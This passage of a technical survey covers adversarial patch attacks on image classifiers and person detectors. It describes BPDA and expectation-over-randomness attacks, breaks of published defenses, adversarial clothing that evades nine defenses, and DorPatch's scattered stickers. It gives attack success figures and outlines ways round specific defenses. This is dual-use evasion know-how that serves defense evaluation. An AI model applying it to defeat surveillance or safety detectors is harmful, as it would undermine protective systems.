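Here x' is the patched image, y the correct label and L the model's loss. If every step of g is smooth, the attacker can compute how the loss depends on each pixel and optimize the patch as usual.

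Many defenses contain steps that aren't smooth, such as a locator's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a small change to the patch lowers its suspicion score from 0.62 to 0.61, the mask stays the same, so the gradient is zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced a way around this called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense to get the output, but substitutes a smooth function for the awkward step when computing the gradient. If the defense leaves most of the image alone, the simplest substitute is to treat g as if it changed nothing:

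∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

For the locator, a closer substitute would be a curve that rises steeply but smoothly around 0.5, so that a drop from 0.62 to 0.61 counts as slight progress. The gradients from this curve are inexact, so the attack often needs more steps.

Random defenses pose a different problem, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be misleading for the next. The attacker can average over many draws:

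∇ E [ f(t(x)) ] = E [ ∇f(t(x)) ]

where t is the defense's random transformation. If the useful part of the gradient is 1 and the random error in a single draw is typically 3, averaging 100 independent draws reduces the error to 0.3. Brown and colleagues' original patch attack already averages over positions and angles, so a patch attacker can simply add the defense's randomness to the list.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defense has made useless to an attacker. They examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference whose resistance to white-box attacks was claimed but not proven. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially.

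The attacks in that study made faint changes to the whole image, but two of the defenses they broke resemble later patch defenses. One resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over more random choices "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to 0%. The other, PixelDefend, used a generative model to make images look more natural before classification. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy and dismissed an attack on the whole pipeline as requiring too much computation, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 9%.

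### Why a failed attack may prove little

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing tools to break all 13 recent defenses they examined, most of which had already been through such a test.

Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Other tests optimized the wrong quantity, so even a perfect optimizer could have failed to break the defense. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs an attack fitted to it.

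Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing because it is flawed rather than because the defense works. Two are that an attacker with less information does better than one with more, and that loosening the limit on the attack doesn't make it more successful. The second is easy to check with patches. A patch that covers the whole image leaves nothing of the object visible, so if the defended model still seems accurate, something is wrong with the attack.

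Training against a weak adaptive attack can also produce a misleading result. One of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke encoded pixel values in discrete steps and trained the model on attacks designed for that encoding. It reached 80% accuracy against the attack used in training but only 30% against Athalye and colleagues' attack, while the same adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. This is a reason for caution about Segment and Complete and PatchZero, whose designers trained the locators on adaptive attacks and then tested the defenses against attacks of the same kind.

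### The break of digital watermarking and local gradients smoothing

Chiang and colleagues applied this approach to existing patch defenses before proposing their own certified defense. They attacked digital watermarking, which masks dense regions of high saliency, and local gradients smoothing, which darkens regions with sharp changes in brightness. To keep the test fair, they used the same networks as the original papers, placed patches only in the corners of the image, and roughly reproduced the published results.

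The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet. The smallest patch covers about 2% of the image.

| Defense | Attacker | 42 × 42 patch | 52 × 52 patch | 60 × 60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | Ignores the defense | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Local gradients smoothing | Accounts for the defense | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital watermarking | Ignores the defense | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital watermarking | Accounts for the defense | 13 | 8 | 5 |

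Hayes claimed 63% accuracy for digital watermarking against 42 × 42 patches. Chiang and colleagues broke the defense with the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the masking step as if it changed nothing.

Naseer and colleagues had already tried that form of BPDA on local gradients smoothing. It succeeded on only 18% of images, which they presented as evidence that the defense was resilient. Chiang and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the smoothing formula itself. The defense's block averages and cut-off have no useful gradient, but the gradient from the darkening step was enough for the attack to work.

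A likely explanation is that the simpler attack keeps raising the patch's contrast without accounting for the defense then darkening it. With the real gradient, the attacker can find patterns that still work after the darkening. Reusing the technique that broke one defense therefore gave a false result on the other, a mistake Tramèr and colleagues later found to be common.

### Later tests of patch defenses by other teams

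Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the detector YOLOv2. *Adversarial YOLO*, the 2021 paper that introduced it, reports that white-box patches lowered the defended detector's average precision (AP) only from 86.91 to 80.30, while the AP of undefended YOLOv2 fell from 88.13 to 33.93. In the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, patches optimized without accounting for the defense lowered AP on the same detector to 57.01 on average and 48.10 in the worst case. The benchmark used different images and turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into masks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attack that doesn't account for the defense shouldn't do more damage than one optimized against it, so the gap suggests that the original attack was weak.

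Segment and Complete also held up in Liu and colleagues' own adaptive test, losing only five points of AP. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) later tested it on image classifiers with almost invisible patches, made by starting from the image's own pixels and penalizing changes that a person would notice. The attack succeeded on 100% of images defended by Segment and Complete, compared with at most 11.6% for earlier patch attacks.

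Dutta and Zhang optimized their patches on the undefended model, so they didn't need access to the segmenter. The attack exploits a known weakness, since the segmenter has to recognize a patch before it can remove it. *Diffusion to Confusion* also found that its naturalistic patches defeated Segment and Complete, and suggests this may be because the segmenter was trained on noise-like patches. The near-invisible patches are a digital threat, for example to a face recognition service that accepts uploaded photographs. Each is made for one image and one exact position, which someone holding a printed board couldn't reproduce.

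For printed patches, the better evidence comes from Zhang, Chang and colleagues, who ran adaptive attacks on several rival defenses while developing Adversarial Spectrum Defense. The table shows AP for an FCOS detector that other researchers had already adversarially trained against faint noise. Its AP on clean images, without an added defense, was 93.87. Patch-feature energy is Kim and colleagues' defense, which limits activations inside the detector.

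| Added defense | Square patch | Patch on T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.54 | 7.17 |
| Segment and Complete | 30.97 | 7.36 |
| Jedi | 37.20 | 18.16 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 41.89 | 13.30 |
| Patch-feature energy | 58.85 | 27.39 |
| NAPGuard | 64.62 | 10.34 |

Segment and Complete made almost no difference. On Faster R-CNN, it left AP unchanged both on clean images and against the square patch, so its masks were probably nearly empty. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that Jedi's designers claimed it could reverse up to 94% of successful attacks, but here it recovered only a small part of the lost AP. NAPGuard and patch-feature energy helped a good deal against the square patch, but neither helped much against the T-shirt.

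These scores may still be too high. Zhang, Chang and colleagues designed three attacks specifically against their own defense, but they attacked Segment and Complete and Jedi with the standard form of BPDA that had misled Naseer and colleagues. They also found no official code for patch-feature energy or local gradients smoothing, so they had to rebuild both from the papers.

### Attacks on diffusion-based purification

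Defenses built on diffusion models are harder to test. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it by running a network dozens of times in sequence, and computing the exact gradient requires keeping all those steps in memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most evaluations of purification treated BPDA as the strongest available attack because it needs no gradient from the defense. DiffPure's designers did compute full gradients, but nobody had systematically compared methods for computing them.

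Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, handled the long chain of steps by adding an objective at intermediate points that makes the model's reconstruction deviate. They report that this was more effective than existing adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient and proposed another attack, arguing that reliable evaluation is resource-intensive but worthwhile.

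All of these attacks use faint changes to the whole image. DiffPure was never very effective against patches, so the attacks matter here mainly because DIFFender, the patch defense by Wei, Kang and colleagues, also depends on a diffusion model. DIFFender's repainting step has the same long chain as DiffPure, but its locating step makes only three pairs of estimates, with one pass through the network per estimate. An attacker could therefore average the gradient over ten repetitions of the locating step with 60 short passes. If the mask then misses the patch, DIFFender doesn't repaint it, and the attacker never needs a gradient through the long chain.

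No published result on these attacks shows that this would defeat DIFFender. But the fact that DiffPure is hard to attack is not a good reason to trust DIFFender's locator.

### The benchmark's adaptive tests

The 2025 benchmark also includes adaptive attacks on the empirical defenses. These attacks easily bypassed Segment and Complete, as well as local gradients smoothing. PAD, which looks for regions that differ from their surroundings, largely withstood them. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender.

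Zheng and colleagues repeated the attacks from the original papers for Segment and Complete, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defense's output to the attack's objective, and for local gradients smoothing, they added a smoothness term. A defense that did well in this test may therefore have withstood only the attack its designers chose.

The benchmark team tested Segment and Complete using Liu and colleagues' own method, but with patches that scale with each person. Liu and colleagues had attacked COCO images with a 100 × 100 patch. This difference in setting was apparently enough to make a near-complete defense weak.

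#### PAD's missing gradients

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's success to its reliance on the Segment Anything Model and on differences in meaning, which make gradients hard to optimize. Because they considered PAD's gradients untraceable, they attacked it indirectly by constraining the patch to stay consistent with its surroundings.

This explanation should lower confidence in PAD. Athalye and colleagues found that most of the defenses they broke had seemed robust because their gradients were hard to use. They also used BPDA to defeat a defense based on JPEG compression, and PAD uses JPEG recompression to produce one of its two maps. The Segment Anything Model is a neural network, so gradients can pass through much of it. The harder obstacles are the cut-offs around it, such as the rule that a suspect area must cover at least half of an outlined region.

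An attacker might be able to defeat PAD without fooling the Segment Anything Model. PAD first keeps the areas with the top fifth of its combined scores, and only those areas can lead to a mask. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking whichever component the rest of the defense depends on, which here would be the two maps.

PAD forces a patch to match its surroundings, which takes away much of the attacker's freedom, and the indirect attack may have failed because such patches are weak. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to approximate both maps with smooth functions, optimize the patch against them, and check that the patch's scores fall. If they fall and the detector still finds the person, PAD has a real strength, but if they don't, the test shows only that the attack failed.

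#### Randomness

According to the benchmark, DIFFender's random noise makes adaptive patches harder to train. That is probably true, but randomness makes a defense more robust only if no single patch works for most of the random draws. If such a patch exists, an attacker can find it by averaging over the draws during training.

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) adds defensive patterns to the image, either a "canary" that the detector should find unless an attack suppresses it, or a "woodpecker" meant to counteract the adversarial patch. In the designers' adaptive test, attacks got past a single canary in 338 samples and a single woodpecker in 228. Against the full, randomized defense, the attacks couldn't produce an effective patch even after long computation. This suggests that varying the patterns helps, but the evidence is one team's failure to break its own defense. Athalye and colleagues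 point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust.

#### "Universal" patch properties

Zheng and colleagues make a different argument for Zmask, which detects excessive activations, and Jedi, which detects high entropy. They argue that an attacker who suppresses either property also weakens the patch. If so, both defenses would hold even against an attacker with perfect gradients.

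Rossolini and colleagues' experiments support this for Zmask, because their patches did less harm the closer they kept the activations to normal. The argument is weaker for Jedi. A design with four colours can have at most 2 bits of entropy per window, out of a possible 8. When Zhang, Chang and colleagues tested four-colour camouflage clothing on FCOS, AP was 9.48 with Jedi and 18.33 without it. Clothing covers more of the body than a patch does, but the result shows that an effective pattern doesn't need high entropy.

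A small drop under adaptive attack can also mean that the defense gave little protection to begin with. Even against patches designed without regard to the defense, Jedi and Zmask protected the benchmark's detectors far less than PAD did. The AP that remains under the strongest attack is a much more useful measure than the drop from the ordinary attack.

### What a proof adds

Testing a defense against more attacks gives a better estimate of its robustness but doesn't guarantee that it will withstand the next one. *PatchGuard* notes that certified accuracy doesn't depend on the choice of attack. Obfuscated gradients can't inflate it, because computing it doesn't involve searching for a patch.

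A modest certified accuracy can be more valuable than an impressive empirical one. Local gradients smoothing appeared to reach 78% accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, but Chiang and colleagues' attack reduced that to 14%. PatchGuard certified 26.0% accuracy on ImageNet against patches of about the same relative size, placed anywhere in the image. The tests used different networks, but PatchGuard's guaranteed minimum is higher than the most that can now be claimed for local gradients smoothing.

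The comparison looks different for person detectors. With one patch from the T-SEA attack on YOLOv3, AP in the benchmark was 32.20 without a defense. It was 87.42 with NutNet and 86.57 with PAD, but only 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 68.50 with DetectorGuard, the two certified defenses. These figures come from one attack, so none of them is a guarantee, even for the certified defenses. ObjectSeeker's actual guarantee covers far fewer objects when the patch is on the person. An operator choosing between the two kinds of defense has to weigh better results on known patches against a low but dependable minimum.

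An attacker can still try to defeat a certified defense by violating the assumptions of its proof, as DorPatch does by spreading its pattern over the image.

### What a credible test must report

Most of the failures described here would have been easier to spot if the original papers had given more detail about their attacks. Drawing on the advice of Athalye and Tramèr and their colleagues, a test of a patch defense should report the following:

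- What the attacker knows and may do. This includes the model's weights, the defense's settings, the patch's size and position, and how the defense draws its random numbers, even if the draws themselves stay secret.
- How the attack handles each step without a usable gradient, and how many random draws it averages. For local gradients smoothing, this choice made the difference between apparent resilience and near-total failure.
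- How accuracy changes with more optimization steps and more starting patterns. In Rao and colleagues' tests, accuracy barely moved between 10 and 100 steps but had roughly halved by 1,000.
- Results for larger patches, up to a size at which the defense has to fail, and for patches made on the undefended model or on other defenses.
- A new attack on the final version of the defense. When Hu and colleagues re-optimized their infrared patch after training, it recovered most of its effect.
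- The worst result for each image across all attacks. If one attack fools half of the images and another fools the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them leaves none. For universal patches, which have to work on many images at once, the test should give the result for the most harmful patch as well as the average.
- The code, the trained model and the attacks that didn't work, so that another team can start where the designers stopped.

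## Whether real patches stay within the assumed size, shape and number

Most defenses assume something about the patch's size, shape, number or position. An attacker who can't defeat a defense under those assumptions may still be able to evade it by printing patches that violate them. The table lists these assumptions for the main kinds of defense.

| Defense | Assumption | What happens if it fails |
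|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | One patch, anywhere, that fits under a single mask | No mask hides the whole patch, so the guarantee lapses |
| De-randomized smoothing | One patch, anywhere, of limited width | The patch touches more strips, until no lead in votes is large enough |
| ObjectSeeker | One patch that a straight line can separate from a recognizable part of the object | Every partial image that shows the object also shows some of the patch |
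| Segment and Complete | A square whose side length is on a fixed list | Shape completion can leave part of the patch visible |
| NutNet | A patch at least one thirtieth as tall as the image | A smaller patch may not fill a single block |
| Feature norm clipping | A patch that reaches few positions in the feature map | The patch needs less strength at each position, so clipping does little |
| Adversarial training | A patch about as large as those in training | Accuracy can collapse, as it did on Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik's face photographs when the patch grew from 15% to 25% of the image |

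For classifiers, position is the least troublesome of these assumptions, because certified defenses allow the patch to be anywhere. Position matters more for object detectors, where a defense such as APEX searches only around suspected people.

In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that defenses locate larger patches more easily but protect the detector less well against them. Irregular shapes weakened some defenses much more than others, often because those defenses work with rectangles or were trained on few shapes.

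### How much of a person the patch covers

With the usual patch side of 0.2 times the diagonal, a person's box 100 pixels wide and 300 tall gives:

diagonal = √(100² + 300²) ≈ 316  side = 0.2 × 316 ≈ 63  area ≈ 4,000

The box contains 30,000 pixels, so the patch covers about 13% of it. If the patch's sides grow by half, to 95 pixels, it covers 9,000 pixels, or 30% of the box, and is almost as wide as the person.

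Zhang and colleagues tested feature norm clipping over this range of sizes, using Faster R-CNN and the attack by Thys and colleagues. They chose clipping because it has no setting for patch size. At the usual size, the clipped detector's average precision (AP) stayed above 53 even under an adaptive attack, which optimizes patches through the defense, compared with 37.30 for the undefended detector. AP under the adaptive attack dropped quickly as the patches grew. At one and a half times the usual side length, the clipped detector did no better than the undefended one.

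Clipping kept AP above 60 at every size against patches that weren't optimized against the defense, so a test without an adaptive attack would not have revealed the problem. Every patch had the same resolution, 300 × 300 pixels, so the larger patches didn't give the attacker more values to optimize. The extra harm had to come from the larger area, which fits the earlier calculation that clipping loses its advantage as the patch reaches more positions.

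### One outfit against nine defenses

Few people could carry a board that large without attracting attention, but clothes can cover even more of the body. Zhang and colleagues therefore optimized patterns for a shirt and trousers on a computer model of a person, rendered from many angles in front of real backgrounds. They printed four sets of clothes. They optimized the first against Faster R-CNN with no defense, the second against Faster R-CNN with AdvOD's training against faint noise, the third against Faster R-CNN with feature norm clipping, and the fourth against all three at once.

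Two actors wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The table shows attack success rates in percent. IDBD is a 2020 defense that looks for regions with high entropy and sharp changes in brightness.

| Defense on Faster R-CNN | Clothes for no defense | Clothes for AdvOD | Clothes for clipping | Clothes for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
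| AdvOD | 5.47 | 76.56 | 7.81 | 64.84 |
| IDBD | 25.00 | 50.78 | 56.25 | 69.53 |
| Universal defensive frame | 72.66 | 71.09 | 33.59 | 81.25 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 28.12 | 78.91 | 13.28 | 82.81 |
| Jedi | 78.91 | 83.59 | 96.88 | 87.50 |
| Patch-feature energy | 92.19 | 65.62 | 75.00 | 94.53 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
| NAPGuard | 96.09 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 96.09 |
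| Feature norm clipping | 95.31 | 46.88 | 99.22 | 98.44 |

The last outfit defeated all nine defenses, with success rates from 64.84% to 98.44%. The paper's abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector, while its tables give 96.09%. The tables are probably right, because every rate in them matches a whole number of frames out of 128, and 96.06% does not.

Only AdvOD and feature norm clipping were tested against clothes optimized to defeat them. The other seven defenses failed against a pattern that wasn't designed to defeat them, so an attack tailored to each could succeed even more often. Tailoring made a large difference for AdvOD, which stopped nearly all the attacks with clothes made for the undefended detector but fewer than a quarter of those with clothes made for AdvOD.

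With either Segment and Complete or NAPGuard, attacks succeeded exactly as often as with no defense in all four columns, so apparently neither defense restored a single detection. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NAPGuard raised AP on Faster R-CNN from 43.67 to 85.92 against one ordinary patch. The two tests used different images, but the contrast suggests that a defense's score against patches is a poor predictor of how well it works against adversarial clothes.

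Computer-rendered images also overstated how well Jedi compares with other defenses. In the digital test, it had the highest AP of the nine defenses against the last outfit, though this was only 17.24. It came fifth against the printed clothes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the less realistic rendering had helped Jedi.

At four metres, most defenses did best when the actor stood side-on, probably because the camera saw less of the pattern. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. In tests from the front and back, local gradients smoothing and the defensive frame worked noticeably better beyond six metres, while the two entropy-based defenses, IDBD and Jedi, worked better close up. Averaged over all angles, the attack's success rate fell with distance against every defense except AdvOD and Jedi, but it stayed above 20% throughout.

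AdvOD's results at long range may partly reflect its difficulty with small objects, which the team also mentions. A physical test with ordinary clothes would have separated this difficulty from the pattern's effect, but the paper reports such a control only for digital images, where random patterns left the undefended detector's AP at 88.52. The physical sample was also small. The actors were 22 and 28 years old and 178 and 188 cm tall, so the results don't show how well the clothes would work on a child or a much shorter adult.

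The outfit is still strong evidence against relying on these nine defenses where people can choose what they wear. A certified defense based on masks would not easily solve this, because a mask large enough to cover the clothes would also cover most of the person.

### DorPatch and the single-region assumption

Attackers can escape a mask by spreading a patch out as well as by enlarging it. *DorPatch* (2024), by He, Ma and colleagues, divides the pattern into small pieces placed across the image, so that no single mask can cover them all. Each piece is at least 7 × 7 pixels, large enough to cut out and stick on. The method repeatedly hides random parts of the image while optimizing the pattern, so the finished pattern still works when a mask covers some of its pieces.

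The test used 1,000 ImageNet images that an undefended ResNet labeled correctly. The attacker knew the network but not PatchCleanser's settings. In the table, PatchCleanser is set up for single patches of up to 3% of the image. The last column shows the share of attacked images that received a wrong label and kept it under every pair of masks. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Area of the pattern | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, PatchCleanser | Wrong label under every pair of masks |
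|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one patch | 3 | 6.2 | 89.1 | 0.0 |
| LaVAN, one patch | 12 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| RP2, scattered stickers | 3 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.8 |
| RP2, scattered stickers | 12 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 5.5 |
| DorPatch | 3 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 49.8 |
| DorPatch | 12 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 87.1 |
| DorPatch, optimized without hiding parts of the image | 3 | 4.7 | 86.7 | 0.0 |

Scattering the pattern defeats PatchCleanser when combined with random hiding, but not on its own. Without the random hiding, PatchCleanser restored accuracy to 86.7%, because each mask removed pieces essential to the attack. Larger masks didn't help the defense. When He and colleagues set PatchCleanser up for patches of up to 12%, accuracy against the 3% pattern was 11.2%.

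In the LaVAN results, an ordinary patch with four times the area the defender assumed left accuracy at 76.2%, even though the guarantee no longer applied. But the attack was not designed to counter the defense. A large single patch optimized to work while partly hidden would probably do much more damage.

#### Why the proof still holds

PatchCleanser's theorem applies only if one of the masks covers the whole patch. DorPatch violates this condition, so its success doesn't contradict the theorem. The DorPatch paper states openly that it drops the restriction to a single region.

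They describe the images in the last column as certified by PatchCleanser. If every pair of masks gives the label "cat", then adding one more patch of the assumed size can't change that label, even if DorPatch produced it. But this doesn't show that the scene would have been labeled "cat" without the attack.

About half of the images with a 3% pattern passed the check with a wrong label. An operator who treated the check as a guarantee for camera images, which Xiang and colleagues don't claim it is, could therefore be badly misled. DorPatch shows that the threat model is too narrow to cover an attacker who uses scattered stickers.

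#### How practical DorPatch is

For the physical test, He and colleagues printed two photographs of street signs, pasted them on a wall and stuck the pieces of the pattern on top. The pattern covered 12% of the image. They filmed from 0.4 and 0.7 metres, at angles of up to 30 degrees and under different lighting. Over 1,000 frames, PatchCleanser's accuracy was at most 2.4%, down from 100% without an attack. When they instead used a single square patch from an earlier attack, its accuracy was between 66.4% and 91.4%, depending on its settings.

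The attack can survive printing and filming, but it was tested on flat photographs at arm's length, which are easy to attack. Preparing it took around 30 minutes, mostly to cut out the pieces, compared with five minutes for the square patch. The attack also depends on access to the target network, since a pattern made for a DenseNet fooled a ResNet only 45.3% of the time.

Other defenses were also weaker against DorPatch. With local gradients smoothing, accuracy was 35.9% against a 3% DorPatch pattern and 99.8% against LaVAN. With digital watermarking, the figures were 19.6% and 98.7%. He et al. argue that every certified defense that assumes a bounded patch is vulnerable to attacks like theirs. That is plausible, but they tested only one certified defense, PatchCleanser.

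### Two or three patches in front of an object detector

Several ordinary patches can also break the single-patch assumption. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one, two and three patches from the T-SEA attack, and the table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people. The certified detectors, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, have no results for three patches.

| Defense | YOLOv3, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | Faster R-CNN, 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches |
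|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 27.14 | 43.67 | 41.04 | 36.52 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 82.09 | 86.12 | 83.57 | 81.42 |
| PAD | 86.57 | 80.24 | 81.31 | 84.74 | 81.31 | 80.94 |
| Segment and Complete | 61.92 | 58.51 | 57.33 | 67.35 | 65.62 | 61.39 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | – | 71.45 | 71.03 | – |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | – | 70.63 | 70.04 | – |

PAD and NutNet beat both certified detectors by 10 to 19 points and stayed above 80 with three patches. Adding patches did little further harm even without a defense, so this was a fairly mild test of the assumption about the number of patches.

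The scores come from one attack, and a better attack could lower any of them, as the clothes lowered NAPGuard's. They therefore don't show that PAD or NutNet is safer than ObjectSeeker against an attacker who can choose the patch. No new attack within the threat model can reduce the number of objects ObjectSeeker certifies. However, its certificates use a looser definition of a detection than AP does, so the certified counts and AP scores aren't comparable.

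ObjectSeeker's score hardly changed with the second patch, but its guarantee for one patch doesn't explain that result. Suppose there is a patch on each side of a pedestrian. Blanking out everything to the left or everything to the right of the pedestrian removes only one of them. To remove both, the defense would have to combine two of its 120 masks, and there are 7,140 such pairs. Zheng and colleagues also warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

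### Wider assumptions and their price

A defender who is unsure of the patch's size can assume a larger one. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with assumed areas up to four times the real one. As the assumed area grew, clean accuracy barely changed, but certified accuracy gradually fell. For a 32 × 32 patch, assuming four times the area requires using the masks for a 64 × 64 patch, which lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 46.1%.

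Covering more shapes also lowers certified accuracy. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it fell by about 18 points when the defense covered every rectangle of up to 1% of the image instead of only squares. Their six mask shapes include 5 × 224, 12 × 83 and 23 × 38 pixels, so a strip of 10 × 50 pixels, for example, fits inside the second. The guarantee also covers irregular patches that fit inside one of the six shapes, but a thin diagonal line from corner to corner fits inside none of them, even if its area is well below 1% of the image.

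To defend against several patches, PatchCleanser can apply several masks at once, but the number of predictions grows very quickly with the number of patches. With 36 mask positions, He and colleagues count 630 predictions to certify an image against one patch, about 198,000 against two and 25.5 million against three. Many of these are duplicates, because different pairings can produce the same masked image. Without them, the totals are about 67,000 for two patches and 2.4 million for three.

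Using more masks would not stop DorPatch. Its pattern can cover 3% of a 224 × 224 image with about 30 separate pieces, and enough masks to hide them all could hide most of the scene. He et al. tested PatchCleanser with two masks at a time but ran only the first round, because running both rounds would have taken too long. Accuracy against the 3% pattern rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

Other defenders try to avoid assumptions about geometry. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) criticizes PatchCleanser for needing to know the patch's size in advance and proposes a defense that works across sizes and locations. *Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) compares parts of an image with a database of known patches, including round, triangular and realistic ones. It can recognize an irregular patch if its features are similar enough to a stored example. This still assumes that new patches will resemble known ones, and trained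 locators have often failed on patches unlike those they had seen. Neither approach offers PatchCleanser's kind of guarantee.

Training the detector to resist strong patterns may be more promising for clothes. PBCAT and Adversarial Spectrum Defense both kept AP above 50 on Faster R-CNN in their designers' adaptive tests with tiled and camouflage clothing. But those patterns are easier to resist than the ones Zhang and colleagues used, which didn't have to repeat or look like camouflage. AdvOD scored 39.6 against camouflage clothing in the PBCAT tests, but 5.97 against an unrestricted pattern made for it. A convincing test of the newer defenses would use unrestricted patterns, optimized against each defense and then printed.

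## What the defenses cost in clean accuracy and computing time

A camera may run for years without an adversarial patch appearing in view. The defense still uses computing time on every frame and can cause wrong answers on harmless scenes.

At 30 frames a second, a camera records 108,000 frames an hour. A defense that wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of them produces 1,080 false alarms an hour. Suppose someone with a patch walks past once a week and stays in view for ten seconds. The patch appears in 300 frames, while the defense raises about 181,000 false alarms that week. Even if it catches every patched frame, only about one alarm in 600 is real.

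False alarms on video would probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A guard could ignore alarms that last less than a second, but a poster that sets off a false alarm will keep doing so for as long as it is in view.

### Accuracy and time side by side

The table compares the main approaches. Scores are comparable only within the same test set, and the times come from different computers. Attacks that account for the defense are marked "adaptive", and all others "ordinary". The newest defense, from *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026), is built for small onboard computers.

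The pedestrian rows are averages over 11 detectors from the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. ImageNet scores are accuracy in percent. The other scores are average precision (AP), except for ObjectSeeker's certified recall. The undefended score for PatchGuard and the ResNet-50 version of de-randomized smoothing is that of an ordinary ResNet-50. The clean score for one-mask agreement counts false alarms as errors.

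| Test set | Defense | Clean, no defense | Clean, defended | Attacked or certified | Patch size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Local gradients smoothing | 76.1 | 69.8 | 0.6, adaptive | 5% of image | – |
| ImageNet | Feature norm clipping | 76.1 | 73.3 | 59.5, adaptive | 5% of image | – |
| ImageNet | PatchBlock, ResNet-50 | 79.5 | – | 68.7, ordinary | – | 0.07 s (laptop) |
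| ImageNet | PatchGuard, BagNet | 76.1 | 54.6 | 26.0, certified | 2% of image | – |
| ImageNet | De-randomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 18.3, certified | 2% of image | 0.15 s |
| ImageNet | De-randomized smoothing, ViT-B | 82–85 | 69.3 | 38.3, certified | 2% of image | 0.03 s |
| ImageNet | PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 84.8 | 83.9 | 62.1, certified | 2% of image | 2.7–2.9 s to certify |
| ImageNet | PatchCURE | – | 81.4 | 53.4, certified | 2% of image | – |
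| ImageNet | MRCert | – | 81.3 | 39.5, certified | 2% of image | 2.4 s to certify |
| ImageNet | One-mask agreement | 82.5 | 69.3 | 69.3, certified detection | 2% of image | – |
| Pedestrians | Segment and Complete | 92.7 | 92.7 | 60.9, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.04 s |
| Pedestrians | Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 92.7 | 63.1, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.06 s |
| Pedestrians | NutNet | 92.7 | 89.4 | 76.5, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.07 s |
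| Pedestrians | Zmask | 92.7 | 91.0 | 56.7, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.4 s |
| Pedestrians | NAPGuard | 92.7 | 92.7 | 75.9, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.5 s |
| Pedestrians | Local gradients smoothing | 92.7 | 86.6 | 71.6, ordinary | Scales with person | 0.8 s |
| Pedestrians | Jedi | 92.7 | 87.9 | 58.9, ordinary | Scales with person | 3.4 s |
| Pedestrians | DIFFender | 92.7 | 86.6 | 56.2, ordinary | Scales with person | 12 s |
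| Pedestrians | PAD | 92.7 | 91.4 | 76.1, ordinary | Scales with person | About 30 s |
| Inria | PBCAT, Faster R-CNN | 96.2 | 95.4 | 77.6, adaptive | Side 0.2 of box diagonal | No added step |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 94.3 | 92.9 | 18.0, certified recall | 1% of image, over object | 121 detector runs |
| COCO labels | PatchDEMUX | 91.1 | 85.3 | 44.9, certified | 2% of image | – |

### False masks

Defenses that remove patches lose clean accuracy when they mask part of an ordinary scene. Zheng and colleagues observed this with NutNet and local gradients smoothing, which tend to treat background as a patch.

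The drop in clean AP varies widely between detectors. PAD lowered it by 1.3 points on average but by 5.0 on YOLOv7. NutNet lowered it by 8.4 points on YOLOv7, and DIFFender lowered it by 15.9 on the transformer-based DDETR. An operator therefore needs the figure for the detector in use rather than an average.

Segment and Complete, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard lose almost no accuracy in this test, but ordinary photographs contain few bold patterns that could trigger a false mask. The clothing study by Zhang and colleagues included a harder test, in which computer-rendered people wear clothes with harmless random textures. The table shows AP for the defenses with the largest effects.

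| Defense | Faster R-CNN | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 63.67 |
| Segment and Complete | 48.46 | 29.60 |
| Universal defensive frame | 73.25 | 76.15 |
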